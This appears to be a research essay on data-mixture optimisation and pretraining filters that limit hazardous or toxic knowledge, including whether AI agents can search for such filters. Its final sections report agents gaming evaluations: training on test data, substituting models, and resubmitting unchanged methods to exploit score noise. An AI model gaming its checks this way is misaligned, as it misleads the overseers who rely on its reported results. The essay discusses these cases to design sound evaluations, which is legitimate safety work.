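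The best documented recipe is probably the one behind the open model Olmo 3. In *Olmix*, Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) tested each step of it separately. They recommend about three trials per source, models of 30 million parameters, and a separate exponential formula for each benchmark. Models with one million parameters ranked mixtures much less reliably than models with 15 million or more (a correlation of 0.73 versus about 0.9). They also found from RegMix's public code that its "1M" models had closer to 15 million parameters.

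A billion-parameter model trained on the mixture with the best predicted score did worse than one trained on a mixture that Chen, Murray and colleagues had kept closer to the corpus's natural proportions. They attribute this to errors in the regression and in extrapolating from small models to large ones.

Other work tries to get more out of each trial:

- Zhao, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *RegMix-D*, use the loss recorded throughout each small run, not just at the end, to plan a mixture that changes during training. They beat RegMix with 128 small models instead of 512.
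- *Nemotron-CLIMB* (2025) groups web text into clusters and refines the mixture in rounds, with later trials concentrated near the mixtures that look best so far.
- Mao and Du (2026), in *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment*, work out which mixtures are most informative to test. In a simulation, their choices ranked mixtures as well as RegMix's random ones with about a quarter fewer runs. The simulation treated their own fitted formula as the truth, so the real saving could be smaller.

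Developers also use these tools on production models. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a system called AutoMixer, which trained about 60 models of roughly half a billion parameters on 60 billion tokens each. This takes far more compute than RegMix. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) reports that tiny models tend to give inaccurate results for mathematics and code, which is one reason to use larger ones. Mixture optimisers do not always help. In *AutoData*, RegMix did worse than random selection on validation loss at all five model sizes when applied to a corpus that NVIDIA had already optimised.

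### The safety version of the problem

For safety, the developer wants the model to be bad at one subject and still good at others. In symbols, the task is to choose the weights *w* that

maximise *L*<sub>forget</sub>(*w*), subject to *L*<sub>retain</sub>(*w*) ≤ *L*<sub>retain</sub>(*w*₀) + ε

where the two *L*s are the losses on the forget and retain domains, *w*₀ is the mixture the developer would otherwise use, and ε is the largest acceptable rise in the retain loss. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. A program could solve the problem for several values of ε and show what each would cost.

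This needs two regressions, but the same trials can supply the data for both, since a small model can be tested on any text. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025) gives a formula that predicts the loss on any chosen domain from the mixture weights, the model's size and the number of training tokens. In principle, the formula could forecast both losses for a large model. It assumes that the developer never repeats text, which is unrealistic for scarce sources.

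Here is an example with three sources and invented numbers. Suppose the trials lead to these predictions, where each name on the right stands for that source's weight:

virology loss = 3.0 × web + 2.8 × biology + 2.0 × virology

biology loss = 3.0 × web + 2.2 × biology + 2.4 × virology

The developer wants the virology loss to be as high as possible and will let the biology loss rise by 0.01.

| Mixture (invented numbers) | Web | Biology | Virology | Virology loss | Biology loss |
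|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80% | 15% | 5% | 2.920 | 2.850 |
| Virology replaced by web text | 85% | 15% | 0% | 2.970 | 2.880 |
| Best mixture within the limit | 82.5% | 17.5% | 0% | 2.965 | 2.860 |
| Best mixture if biology can't exceed 15% | 81.7% | 15% | 3.3% | 2.937 | 2.860 |

Replacing all the virology with web text harms the model's knowledge of biology too much, but replacing half of it with general biology solves the problem. If the developer has already used all the available general biology papers, however, the best permitted mixture keeps two thirds of the virology, because nothing else in the corpus can teach enough biology. The optimiser is useful here because it finds which data to add to compensate for what is removed, which someone adjusting a filter threshold would not look for.

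The last row depends on a limit on supply. Chen, Murray and colleagues found that such limits work best when the developer lets trial mixtures exceed them and applies them only when choosing the final mixture. The same should hold for the limit on retain loss, because a small trial model that is bad at biology does no harm and shows how the loss responds.

Real regressions may not be accurate enough for a limit as tight as 0.01. RegMix's decision trees had a mean squared error of 0.04 on new mixtures, or a typical error of about 0.2. That is accurate enough to rank mixtures that differ greatly, which is all Liu and colleagues needed. To apply a limit on the retain loss, a developer has to know the size of a small change, so they would want many extra trials close to the intended mixture and a larger run to check the answer.

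### Why hazardous knowledge is a poor fit

Suppose the third source contained only hazardous documents. If they taught the model no more general biology than web pages do, replacing them with web pages would raise the forget loss without reducing the model's knowledge of general biology. The best weight for the source would then be zero, and finding it would not require training 512 small models.

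In a real corpus, hazardous documents are scattered through ordinary sources. They make up one in a thousand documents in the billion-document example. Halving the weight of web text would remove half of the hazardous pages and half of the harmless ones, so the hazardous share of web text would stay the same. To give hazardous text its own weight, someone must first build a classifier to separate it, and that classifier can already filter the data.

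A regression would also have little evidence about such a small source. RegMix bases its random weights on each source's natural size, so that it doesn't recommend more of a source than exists. For a source that makes up 0.1% of the corpus, fewer than 20 of the 512 trials would be expected to give it even 0.01% of the training text, and nearly all the rest would contain practically none of it. By contrast, Mao and Du's design includes many trials that give a source a weight of exactly zero, but most of the others give it half or all of the training text, so the regression would have to interpolate the effects of amounts in between.

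That guess could be badly wrong, because learning doesn't always increase smoothly with exposure. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, trained models on web text mixed with invented biographies and tested whether they could recall the facts. A model with 410 million parameters recalled almost nothing when biographies made up 30% of the text, but about 80% of the facts when they made up 40%. Longer training barely helped below the share at which recall jumped. A model with 70 million parameters still recalled almost nothing when biographies made up 20% of the text, even after seeing each one about 3,000 times.

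Gu and colleagues explain that a model has limited capacity, which training allocates to whatever reduces the loss most. The model therefore doesn't learn rare facts until they are common enough or the model is big enough. This means the critical share falls as models grow, roughly as a power law. An optimiser that relied on small models could find that some amount of hazardous text has no effect, and recommend a mixture from which a large model would learn a great deal. Measuring loss instead of accuracy doesn't solve this, because Gu and colleagues saw the same sudden changes in validation loss.

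The share of hazardous text is also an incomplete measure of the danger. Gu and colleagues got models to memorise more by training them on a random subset of the biographies, so each remaining fact appeared more often. By the same logic, a hundred documents that repeat one dangerous method could teach a model more than a hundred that each describe a different one, although both sets have the same weight.

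### Weights for borderline text

The difficult decisions are about text that is probably harmless but close to the subject being filtered. In *Deep Ignorance*, the strong filter removed all the midtraining text that the blocklist flagged but the classifier cleared, the weak filter kept all of it, and nobody tested keeping a fraction in between, such as a third.

An optimiser could search such options if its weights applied to bands of classifier scores instead of sources. For example, a developer could divide text on each of virology, laboratory methods and clinical medicine into low, middle and high scores, making nine groups, plus a tenth for the rest of the corpus. An ordinary filter is a special case in which every band gets either its natural weight or none. Mixture tools can already work with groups of this kind. Chen, Murray and colleagues used 24 topics, and the survey by Chen, Miao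 and colleagues describes a study in which grouping text by topic produced better models than grouping it by source.

By the rule of about three trials per group, ten groups need 33 runs. With 30-million-parameter models trained on 3 billion tokens, these runs would take about 12 H100-hours in total at the chip speed assumed earlier. With billion-parameter models trained on 20 billion tokens, they would take about 2,750 H100-hours, or 18% of the compute for one *Deep Ignorance* model. Almost any laboratory could do the smaller runs, but they can measure only loss, and the models may be too small to store the facts in question.

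The random mixtures should include some that leave out whole bands. When Chen, Murray and colleagues mixed data by topic, trials that omitted some topics led to better final mixtures than trials that included a little of every topic. They suggest that some web topics, such as adult content, are best left out entirely, and a regression can learn that only from trials without them.

Choosing the weights together has an advantage over testing each band alone because it can account for how groups of text affect each other. Mao and Du reanalysed RegMix's trials and found that full biomedical articles looked like one of the less useful sources on their own, but combined with web text they lowered the loss far more than the separate effects would suggest. Removing borderline biomedical papers could therefore do more damage in one corpus than in another, and tuning the threshold on a different corpus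 wouldn't reveal this.

A developer who only wants to pick a threshold for a single classifier should just try four or five values. A data-mixture optimiser becomes useful when there are several subjects to balance, or when the developer can add other text to make up for what the filter removes.

### Toxic language

The best share of toxic language in training data may be above zero, in which case an optimiser could search for it. Early evidence came from *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), for which Longpre, Yauney and colleagues trained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on differently filtered data. They scored documents with Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier, and removed those that scored above a threshold, which they varied from 0.95 down to 0.3.

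Models trained on the filtered text produced less toxic language, but they were also worse at recognising it, even after Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned every model for that task. They also did worse on most kinds of question answering. A company building a chatbot would therefore want a different threshold from one building a tool for moderating comments. Filtering for quality improved performance on ordinary tasks but made the models' output more toxic.

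*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* also measures how toxic a model is after its developer tries to make it less toxic. The researchers trained billion-parameter models on C4 mixed with 4chan posts, which made up 0% to 25% of the text in five-point steps, with two models at each step. They kept the amount of C4 constant at about 20 billion tokens.

They then tried several ways of reducing toxicity. For steering, they trained simple classifiers to detect toxic text from the activations of individual attention heads, which are small components of the network. They picked the 30 heads whose classifiers worked best and shifted those heads' activations away from toxicity as the model generated text. They also tried preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse answers. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts, and the loss on ordinary web text.

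| Training data | Later treatment | Toxigen | Real Toxicity Prompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Clean | Medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Clean | Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong steering | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |
| Clean | Preference training | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
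| 10% 4chan | Preference training | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

The fairest comparison is between the third and fourth rows. With weak steering, the model trained on 4chan data was no more toxic than the clean model with medium steering, and it lost less of its general ability. Strong steering made the 4chan model much less toxic still, but also greatly increased its loss.

The proposed explanation concerns how networks store concepts. A network has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions, so the directions that stand for different concepts overlap. The researchers define the entanglement of concept *i* as

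max<sub>*j* ≠ *i*</sub> |*v*<sub>*i*</sub> · *v*<sub>*j*</sub>|

where each *v* is a direction of length 1. A value near 1 means that some other concept lies along almost the same line, so pushing the model away from the first also disturbs the second. In a toy network with only four dimensions, a concept's entanglement fell as its share of the training data rose. In the larger models, simple classifiers could detect toxicity a little more accurately from the activations of a model that had read 4chan. A model that has seen plenty of abuse seems to represent it more separately, which makes it easier to suppress.

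The best share depended on the treatment. It was 10% with steering. With preference training, Toxigen scores were lowest at 15%, and scores on the other set were lowest at 10%. Ordinary fine-tuning gained very little at any share. As with text about AI misbehaviour, a search that tested only base models would go wrong, because it would choose 0%.

The type of regression matters too. A parabola fitted to the Toxigen scores after preference training has its lowest point at a 4chan share of about 14%. A straight line fitted to the same five scores slopes downwards, so using it to pick the mixture would mean choosing as much 4chan as possible. The exponential formula from the data-mixing laws also fails here, because it can only rise or only fall as one source replaces another. Decision trees or Mao and Du's formula, which includes products of weights, could represent a score that falls and then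 rises.

There are good reasons not to copy the 10% figure. The researchers say developers should find their own, since the best figure probably depends on the size of the model and its corpus. Ordinary web text also lies somewhere between C4, which is unusually clean, and 4chan, which is unusually vile. The models with more 4chan data also trained on more text in total. Finally, the benefit depends on steering, which anyone who downloaded the model's weights could switch off. They would then have a more toxic model than if the developer had never added 4chan data.

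The same experiment included an attack that searches for strings that make a model comply with harmful requests. With strong steering, the attack worked on 38.5% of 200 requests against the 10% model and 46% against the clean one. That gap is about 1.5 standard errors, so it could easily be due to chance.

*No Safe Dose* (2026) tested image generators with nothing to offset the unsafe training data. The share of unsafe pictures they produced rose steadily as the training data included more of them, from 16.6% when no training images were unsafe to 20.6% when 1.2% were. The untreated language models behaved in much the same way up to a 4chan share of 20%, so the two studies don't conflict.

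*No Safe Dose* also found that the proportion of unsafe images mattered, not their absolute number. This suits mixture tools, which copy proportions from small runs to large ones. If toxic language works the same way, a small run with 5% toxic text should indicate how a large run with 5% will behave. Hazardous knowledge may instead depend on the number of documents, as data poisoning does.

### Rewriting and tagging

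Developers can also rewrite toxic text instead of keeping or deleting it. *Safety Pretraining* used harmful web pages to make about 100 billion tokens of new text. In one example, a web page for a postcard of a lynching becomes a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what happened and why it was wrong. The researchers also turned the most harmful pages into dialogues in which an assistant declines a request and explains why, and then rewrote those dialogues as educational articles.

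They marked other harmful passages with a special tag. A model trained this way learns to predict the tag when text is turning harmful, so the software that generates its answers can favour continuations where the tag is unlikely. Together, these measures cut the success rate of attacks on a 1.7-billion-parameter model from 38.8% to 8.4%. The model did no worse on standard benchmarks, but it refused somewhat more harmless requests.

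*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* tested tagging alone, which means labelling each training text as toxic or non-toxic and then asking the model for non-toxic text. This lowered the Toxigen score from 41.4 to 19.0 but barely changed the score on the other set of prompts.

The evidence on rewriting is also mixed. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) shows that a capable general-purpose model can rewrite toxic text without a specialised classifier. In *Detoxification for LLM* (2026), rewriting toxic passages cut the probability that GPT2-XL, an old model, produced toxic output from 0.42 to 0.18. But in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026), which used very small models, rewriting the 3.39% of sentences that were toxic reduced social bias surprisingly little. The researchers suspect that the rewriting model introduced biases of its own. Deleting the toxic sentences reduced bias much more but slightly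 harmed performance. Deleting the same number of harmless sentences harmed performance equally and didn't reduce bias.

The developer has to decide how much of the toxic text to keep, tag, rewrite or delete. Nobody can work out the best split in advance, and the studies above each tested only a few splits. Mixture tools were built for this kind of problem.

### Has anyone optimised a mixture for safety?

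No published study seems to have used a pretraining mixture optimiser with a safety objective. AutoMixer's listed goals are all capabilities, such as coding and mathematics. Chen, Miao and colleagues mention safety mainly as a side effect of the data mixture, and list linking the two more closely as future work.

The nearest example is *AutoMixAlign* (2025), a post-training method. It trains a specialist model for each goal, then adjusts the mixture during preference training to favour the goals on which the main model lags furthest behind its specialist. In an experiment with helpfulness, coding and harmlessness as the goals, the harmlessness specialist had a perfect score on Toxigen but had become worse at the other two. The model trained on the automatic mixture improved on every benchmark and had the best average. This shows that a mixture tool can balance safety against ability when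 each has its own training data. It provides little evidence on whether such a tool could keep out hazardous knowledge, because the tool only decided how many examples of good behaviour to add.

Toxic language would be the sensible place to try this in pretraining. The billion-parameter models in the 4chan experiment took at most 192 H100-hours each. A search over the shares of clean, toxic, tagged and rewritten text would need about 15 such runs by the three-per-group rule, or up to 2,880 H100-hours, not counting post-training. That is less than a fifth of the compute used for one *Deep Ignorance* model. Fifteen runs would be barely enough, though, because a formula that includes every product of two shares has ten constants to fit, and each toxicity score varies with the random seed.

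## Can AI agents run the search for better filters?

A mixture optimiser can only adjust weights that someone has already defined. An AI agent can write a new selection program, run it, read the score and rewrite the program, which covers much more of what a researcher does. Agents did this kind of work in several experiments in 2026. The two closest to filter research, *AutoData* and Curation-Bench, were both meant to make models more capable.

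### How AutoData searches

In *AutoData*, published in September, the agents worked on ClimbMix, an NVIDIA corpus of 553 million documents. Each program had to choose about 14.4 million (2.6%) of them. It could use each document's length, topic, format, frequency of repeated phrases, and perplexity, which measures how badly a small language model predicts the text.

At each step, the agent read a summary of earlier programs and their scores, then wrote a new program. The system sampled 880,000 of the documents the program chose, trained four 125-million-parameter models on them with different random seeds, and returned the average score. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro each ran two searches of 200 steps, one to lower validation loss and one to raise CORE, an average over 22 ordinary tests, adjusted so that guessing scores zero. Each search took about 133 H100-hours.

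GPT-5.5 wrote the best program for validation loss at step 93. It works like this:

1. Choose a third of the documents completely at random.
2. Draw more documents at random in groups of three, and score each one.
3. Subtract up to half the average score for the document's topic and format, so that a few kinds of text don't crowd out the rest.
4. Add random noise to the scores and keep the highest-scoring document in each group.

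The score in the second step is

*s* = *d* + *p* × (*d* + 1)/2 + *l* + *r*

where *d* measures how varied the wording is and *p* how predictable the text is, both from −1 to 1. The other two terms are penalties for an unusual length (*l*) and an unusual number of characters per token (*r*). Predictable text is usually fluent, but it may also be boilerplate that repeats the same phrases. Boilerplate has a *d* close to −1, so multiplying *p* by (*d* + 1)/2 gives it almost no credit for being predictable.

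The noise makes each document's chance of being selected from its group proportional to *e*<sup>*s*</sup>, where *s* is its score. A document that scores 1 in a group with two that score 0 is selected only 58% of the time. This keeps the selected text varied, which is sensible when the aim is a capable model.

Letting a random share of documents through unchecked would be a bad design for a safety filter. In the billion-document example, a filter that did this for a third of the corpus would pass about 333,000 of the million hazardous documents, compared with 50,000 for a classifier with 95% recall. Gemini's best program chose 85% of its documents at random. No more than 6% of any model's programs for validation loss used plain thresholds, as most safety filters do. An agent with a safety goal might well choose differently, but it couldn't simply reuse these programs.

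The features also limit what an agent can find, and none of them indicates whether a document is hazardous. Adding more general features would not help much. On a smaller pool, GPT-5.5 did as well with only length and phrase repetition as with all eight features. To filter for safety, the agent would need scores from a hazard classifier, or labelled text to build one.

### How large were the gains?

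The table compares random selection with the two best programs, one from each kind of search. Validation loss is in bits per byte, where lower is better. Each figure is the average of three training runs.

| Parameters | Loss, random | Loss, loss program | Loss, CORE program | CORE, random | CORE, loss program | CORE, CORE program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.9484 | 0.9475 | 0.9529 | 0.104 | 0.104 | 0.114 |
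| 286 million | 0.8477 | 0.8473 | 0.8474 | 0.140 | 0.157 | 0.143 |
| 537 million | 0.7806 | 0.7802 | 0.7791 | 0.205 | 0.196 | 0.201 |
| 897 million | 0.7346 | 0.7349 | 0.7334 | 0.236 | 0.237 | 0.239 |
| 1.38 billion | 0.7055 | 0.7065 | 0.7064 | 0.261 | 0.265 | 0.273 |

At 125 million parameters, the loss program beat random selection by 0.0009, or about 0.1%. This tiny improvement is probably real, because it is several times the variation between runs. At 1.38 billion parameters, random selection had a slightly lower loss than both programs, and the difference was about as large as the variation between its own runs.

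*AutoData* reports the best loss at every size up to 897 million parameters, but with two different programs. The loss program was best at the two smallest sizes, and the CORE program was best at 537 and 897 million. At 125 million parameters, the CORE program had clearly higher loss than random selection. A researcher who chose between the programs by their loss on the smallest model would have rejected the CORE program, even though it had the lower loss at the two larger sizes.

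The CORE results at the largest size look better, with the CORE program scoring 0.273 and random selection 0.261. With three runs each, that difference is about 1.5 standard errors, and the paper reports that none of its CORE gains is statistically significant. At 537 million parameters, both programs scored below random selection.

The agents' lead over methods designed by people was much larger. At 125 million parameters, a quality classifier adapted from the DCLM project had a loss of 0.9954, and RegMix had 0.9550. But these methods did worse than random selection at every size, so beating them is weak evidence of skill. NVIDIA had already curated the corpus, which left little to improve. The validation text also came from ClimbMix, so a random selection resembles it. Any method that changes the mixture of text therefore starts at a disadvantage.

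A search for safety filters might get a clearer signal, because a good filter, such as Rathi and Radford's, changes the loss on the forbidden subject by far more than 0.1%. Comparing two good filters, or measuring their side effects on neighbouring subjects, would still require detecting much smaller differences.

### Do agents explore or only adjust?

*Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, from June, introduced Curation-Bench, a test in which the agent can change only the training data. Most of the experiments use LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about pictures. The agent chose 10,000 of 665,000 fine-tuning examples, and a fixed program then trained and tested the model. The agent had ten attempts to improve its choice. The score is an average over eight benchmarks.

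The model scored 28.8 before fine-tuning and 37.1 after training on all the examples. It averaged 31.9 when trained on random sets of 10,000 examples, and two published selection methods scored 33.3 and 33.2. Claude Code, a coding agent running Opus 4.7, averaged 33.7 over three sessions. OpenAI's Codex averaged 33.3, and agents built on two open-weight models averaged 33.2 and 32.8.

These figures use each session's best attempt, so luck accounts for part of the lead over random selection. The best of ten random sets scored 32.5, which is a fairer comparison. LESS, an older method that estimates each example's influence on the target tests, scored 33.6 using about as much computation as ten agent attempts. The agents therefore matched good existing methods without clearly beating them.

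The agents ran experiments reliably, completing more than 500 attempts with fewer than ten crashes that they caused themselves. But they explored little. In one session, Claude Code first balanced the sources of its examples and removed examples without pictures, which scored 33.06. It then spent most of the session changing how many examples came from each source, and finished at 33.74.

The researchers tried four ways of making Claude Code explore more. A language model then labelled each of Claude Code's attempts by criteria such as whether it used a new kind of method and whether it was a shallow adjustment.

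| Instructions | Average score | Best score | New kind of method | Shallow adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic task only | 33.7 | 34.0 | 27% | 47% |
| List of possible strategies | 33.8 | 34.0 | 43% | 46% |
| Optional summaries of papers | 33.6 | 33.7 | 38% | 37% |
| Must give evidence for each change | 32.9 | 33.3 | 34% | 9% |
| Must cite and adapt a published method | 34.0 | 34.9 | 67% | 0% |

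Suggestions changed the agent's written plans more than its actions. Demanding evidence made its reasoning more careful but lowered its scores. Only the requirement to cite and adapt a published method both widened the search and raised the best score.

The program that scored 34.9 chose examples on which the model had a high loss, since the model could learn the most from them, but dropped those with the very highest loss, which were probably incoherent. It beat both published methods even when they used ten times as many examples. However, scores from the three sessions with this requirement ranged from 32.6 to 34.9, and the lowest was barely better than the best random set. The instructions also made the agent rotate between kinds of method and banned some overused ideas, so it's unclear which rule helped.

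Adjusting a safety filter's thresholds is useful, but a large improvement may need a different method. Rathi and Radford got much better results by filtering tokens instead of documents. An agent that only tuned a document classifier would not find this method, but one that had to adapt published methods might take it from their paper.

Curation-Bench also includes one pretraining task, which is closer to testing a filter. Claude Code filtered pairs of images and captions for CLIP, a model that learns to match the two. Each attempt trained a model from scratch and took about four H100-hours, half of that for testing. The average score over 38 tests was 0.134 with all the data, 0.147 with the best published filter and 0.166 with the agent's filter. This is the strongest evidence from either experiment that an agent can design a pretraining filter, although it comes from one agent and a small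 image model.

Giving agents more attempts also helped. Claude Code's average result on the LLaVA task kept improving over as many as 50 attempts. Agents can also find flaws in the benchmarks, as one did when Hugging Face, which hosts many open models, had it search for better mixtures of vision-language data.

### Can an agent search without training a model each time?

Mi, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Data Darwinism Part II*, removed model training from the search. Their system, DataEvolve, writes instructions for cleaning scientific and technical web text. In each round, one language model writes the instructions, another applies them to 500 documents, and a third rates a sample of 50 results on a scale from 1 to 10. The system ran 30 rounds for each of eight categories of text.

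The researchers then trained 3-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens. The average score on 18 benchmarks was 40.17 with raw text, 41.20 with a set of instructions that the judge had rated lower, and 44.13 with the set it had rated highest. The judge had therefore ranked these two sets correctly without any training runs. Each run took about 6,250 H100-hours by the usual formula.

MMLU, a common-sense test and two medical exams account for almost 90% of the improvement over raw text. The model trained on raw text scored close to guessing on all four. The cleaned text may have taught the model more facts, or it may have helped the model learn how to answer multiple-choice questions. The average doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

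A judge that reads documents is even riskier for safety filtering. It can detect broken formatting, but it can't measure how much a model will learn from the hazardous documents that remain after filtering.

Replacing the judge with short training runs isn't a complete solution either. Mi and colleagues warn that differences between cleaning methods often appear only after hundreds of billions of tokens, and that rankings can reverse before then. Their best method's lead over raw text grew from 2.49 points halfway through training to 3.96 at the end.

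### Has an agent searched for a safety filter?

No published experiment seems to have used an agent to optimise a pretraining filter for safety. The systems described above were all designed to improve models' abilities, as was *CurateEvo* (2026), which rewrites the code that prepares post-training data for agents.

The nearest example is *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which used AlphaEvolve to search for better probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. In AlphaEvolve, language models repeatedly modify the best programs found so far. Rathi and Radford's filter also uses a model's activations to classify text, so a similar search could improve the classifier inside a filter. The search would not show what a model trained on the filtered text had learned.

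Agents have done well at safety research when scores come quickly. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Claude Opus 4.8 look for post-training methods that reduce faults such as deception and sycophancy. Each attempt trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. For all ten faults, the best method also worked on a test the agents had never seen, and the methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic also had Claude Sonnet 5 correct an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score in 60 hours, compared with 72% for the released model.

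Success on small models doesn't always carry over to production models. In an earlier Anthropic experiment, described in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues), agents far outperformed people at training a strong model with a weak model's labels. But when the researchers tried one of the best methods on a production model, it gained only half a point, which was within the noise.

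Post-training suits this kind of search because half an hour of training can visibly change an existing model's behaviour, whereas testing each pretraining filter means training a new model.

### What would an agent need?

The experiments so far are enough to design a task for an agent working on safety filters. Medicine, the proxy domain Rathi and Radford used, would be a good first subject.

The agent needs a pool of real web text with trusted labels for medicine, neighbouring subjects such as biology, and everything else. Part of the pool should stay hidden from the agent and keep the natural proportions of the web, since an even split between categories would greatly exaggerate a classifier's precision. The agent's program should be able to remove single tokens as well as documents; otherwise the agent could not discover token filtering. The system should replace any text the program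 removes, so that every model trains on the same amount.

**A forget score above the floor.** On small models, the best available measure is the loss on medical papers after a short, fixed amount of fine-tuning on medicine. Two reference models would give the score a scale, one trained on unfiltered data and one on data with almost all the medicine removed:

forget score = (*L*<sub>filter</sub> − *L*<sub>none</sub>) / (*L*<sub>strict</sub> − *L*<sub>none</sub>)

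Here *L*<sub>filter</sub> is the loss with the agent's filter, *L*<sub>none</sub> the loss with no filter and *L*<sub>strict</sub> the loss with the strictest one. If these were 2.95, 2.80 and 3.00, the filter would score 0.75. The difference between *L*<sub>none</sub> and *L*<sub>strict</sub> must be many times the variation between random seeds. The score should also rank token filtering above document filtering when both harm biology equally, as Rathi and Radford found.

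The system should run separate retain tests for biology, chemistry and general text, because an average can hide a loss in one of them. In *ParetoRSI-Gym*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to choose fine-tuning data for five subjects at once. The best checkpoint from Claude Code's runs on one model improved by 6.9 points in code and 4.3 in medicine but fell by 4.4 in mathematics. The system could reject any filter with a compute penalty above, say, 5% in any subject.

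Chen, Wen and Kirchner reject a method only if the trained model's confidence interval on a capability test lies entirely below the original model's. Under this rule, a noisy test would let through a method that harms capability. For a filter, requiring evidence that the loss in biology is below the limit would be safer, though it would take more training runs.

The agent should not be able to change the **training harness**, the software that trains and tests each model. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), which gave agents more freedom, some agents trained on test data or substituted a different model for the one they were meant to improve. Curation-Bench is a better example to follow, because it fixes the model, settings and tests, checks each dataset before training, and records every attempt. Training the small models with a low learning rate should reduce the risk that the fixed settings favour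 the wrong dataset.

**A held-out larger run.** The agent should never see the results of the final test. For this test, the researchers would train larger models with the best few filters, give them medical exams, and measure how much further training restores the missing knowledge. Testing larger models is necessary because the small gains in loss in *AutoData* had disappeared at eleven times the size of the model used in the search.

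Such a task would take about 1,500 H100-hours, roughly a tenth of the computation for one *Deep Ignorance* model. About 420 of those hours would go to 200 attempts with 113-million-parameter models, using 20 tokens per parameter and two seeds. The other 1,080 or so would go to training four models with 1.8 billion parameters, one unfiltered and three with the best filters. This estimate leaves out the fine-tuning, the classifiers and the agent itself.

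A filter for medicine would be useless against weapons text, so the useful result would be the agent's procedure for building filters. The researchers could test that procedure on a subject the agent had never worked on, using new labels. This test is demanding, because methods don't always transfer. When Wen and colleagues moved two of their agents' methods from chat data to mathematics and code, one worked on both and the other failed on code. If the procedure passed, experts could define the real target and pay for a training run to confirm the result at about 7 billion parameters, the size at which O'Brien and colleagues got clear results on biothreat knowledge.

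## How can an automated search produce a filter that only looks good?

When an agent tries 200 filters and keeps the one with the best score, that score usually overstates how good the filter is. Part of the score may be due to luck. The filter may also exploit a weakness in the tests or do damage they don't measure. These problems can arise even if the agent doesn't cheat, and each needs its own check.

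### Luck

Two small models trained on the same data with different random seeds get slightly different scores. Suppose 200 filters are equally good, and their scores differ only by chance and follow a bell curve. We would expect the best score to be about 2.75 standard deviations above the average, compared with 1.54 for 10 filters and 3.24 for 1,000.

*AutoData* reports the spread between training runs for six ways of choosing data at 125 million parameters. On CORE, its average over ordinary tests, the standard deviations ranged from 0.0023 to 0.0125, and pooling them gives about 0.0067. The search averaged four seeds, which halves this to about 0.0033. If 200 programs were equally good, the best score among them would still beat their average by about 0.009 by chance. The search's winner led random selection by 0.010 in the final comparison, but a lead of that size in the search alone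 would have been very weak evidence that the program was better.

Validation loss is much less noisy. The standard deviation for random selection was 0.0002, so the same calculation gives a lucky lead of about 0.0003, a third of the winner's actual lead of 0.0009. But *AutoData* trained all four models on the same sample of documents, so averaging their scores couldn't cancel out a lucky sample.

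The remedy is to retrain the winner with new seeds and a new sample, and to ignore its old score, which the search picked for being high. If the filters were equally good, the retrained winner would be expected to score only average. If they really differ, the share of the lead expected to survive is

τ² / (τ² + σ²)

where τ is the standard deviation of the filters' true quality and σ that of the noise. When the two are equal, half the lead disappears. Retraining the best five and reporting the highest score repeats the mistake on a smaller scale, so the reported figure should come from yet another run.

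Noise can also look like overfitting. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that enter machine-learning competitions. In earlier work, the share of runs that won medals was 9 to 13 percentage points higher when an agent's final entry was chosen by its true test score instead of its validation score. Hambardzumyan and colleagues fixed the data splits, hid the answers from the agents and kept a separate set of data for choosing the final entry. Their agents then kept improving for 72 hours, which suggests that the earlier problem came from noisy evaluation rather than memorised data.

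Some agents deliberately exploit noise in their scores. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports 39 cases of cheating by its agents. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a better score. One reasoned that "it's just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". A program can prevent this by recognising repeated code and averaging its scores.

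Published comparisons of filters can also depend on a noisy baseline. The weak filter in *Deep Ignorance* seemed to raise the LAMBADA score by seven points. In another comparison in the same paper, the unfiltered model scored almost five points higher than in the first, which cuts the gain to about two points.

### Learning the test

A filter can lower the forget score by removing the answers to the test questions and little else. Suppose a medical exam asks about 500 diseases. An agent that knew the questions could delete every page that describes one of those diseases, and the model would fail the exam despite having learned about thousands of others.

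An automated search can accidentally produce a filter that looks better than it is. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filter on data that included papers experts had used to write the WMDP-Bio questions. WMDP's creators didn't say which question came from which paper, so nobody else can set aside the questions on which the filter had an advantage. To limit overfitting, O'Brien and colleagues did little tuning of their classifier, but an automated search might adjust it hundreds of times. WMDP has also been public since March 2024, so an agent may have been trained on the questions.

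Test scores can also change for reasons unrelated to knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues added false biology, written by Claude, to the training data, expecting it to suppress biothreat knowledge further, but scores often rose. The researchers suspect that text that only sounded like biology had helped the models use test-taking tricks.

To detect this kind of overfitting, someone else should write a second set of questions from different sources, covering parts of the subject that the first set leaves out. A filter that removed the subject would lower scores on both sets. *SpecBench* (2026) found a similar problem in coding agents. Strong and weak agents alike passed nearly all the tests they could see, but the weaker ones did much worse on hidden tests, and even the strongest did somewhat worse.

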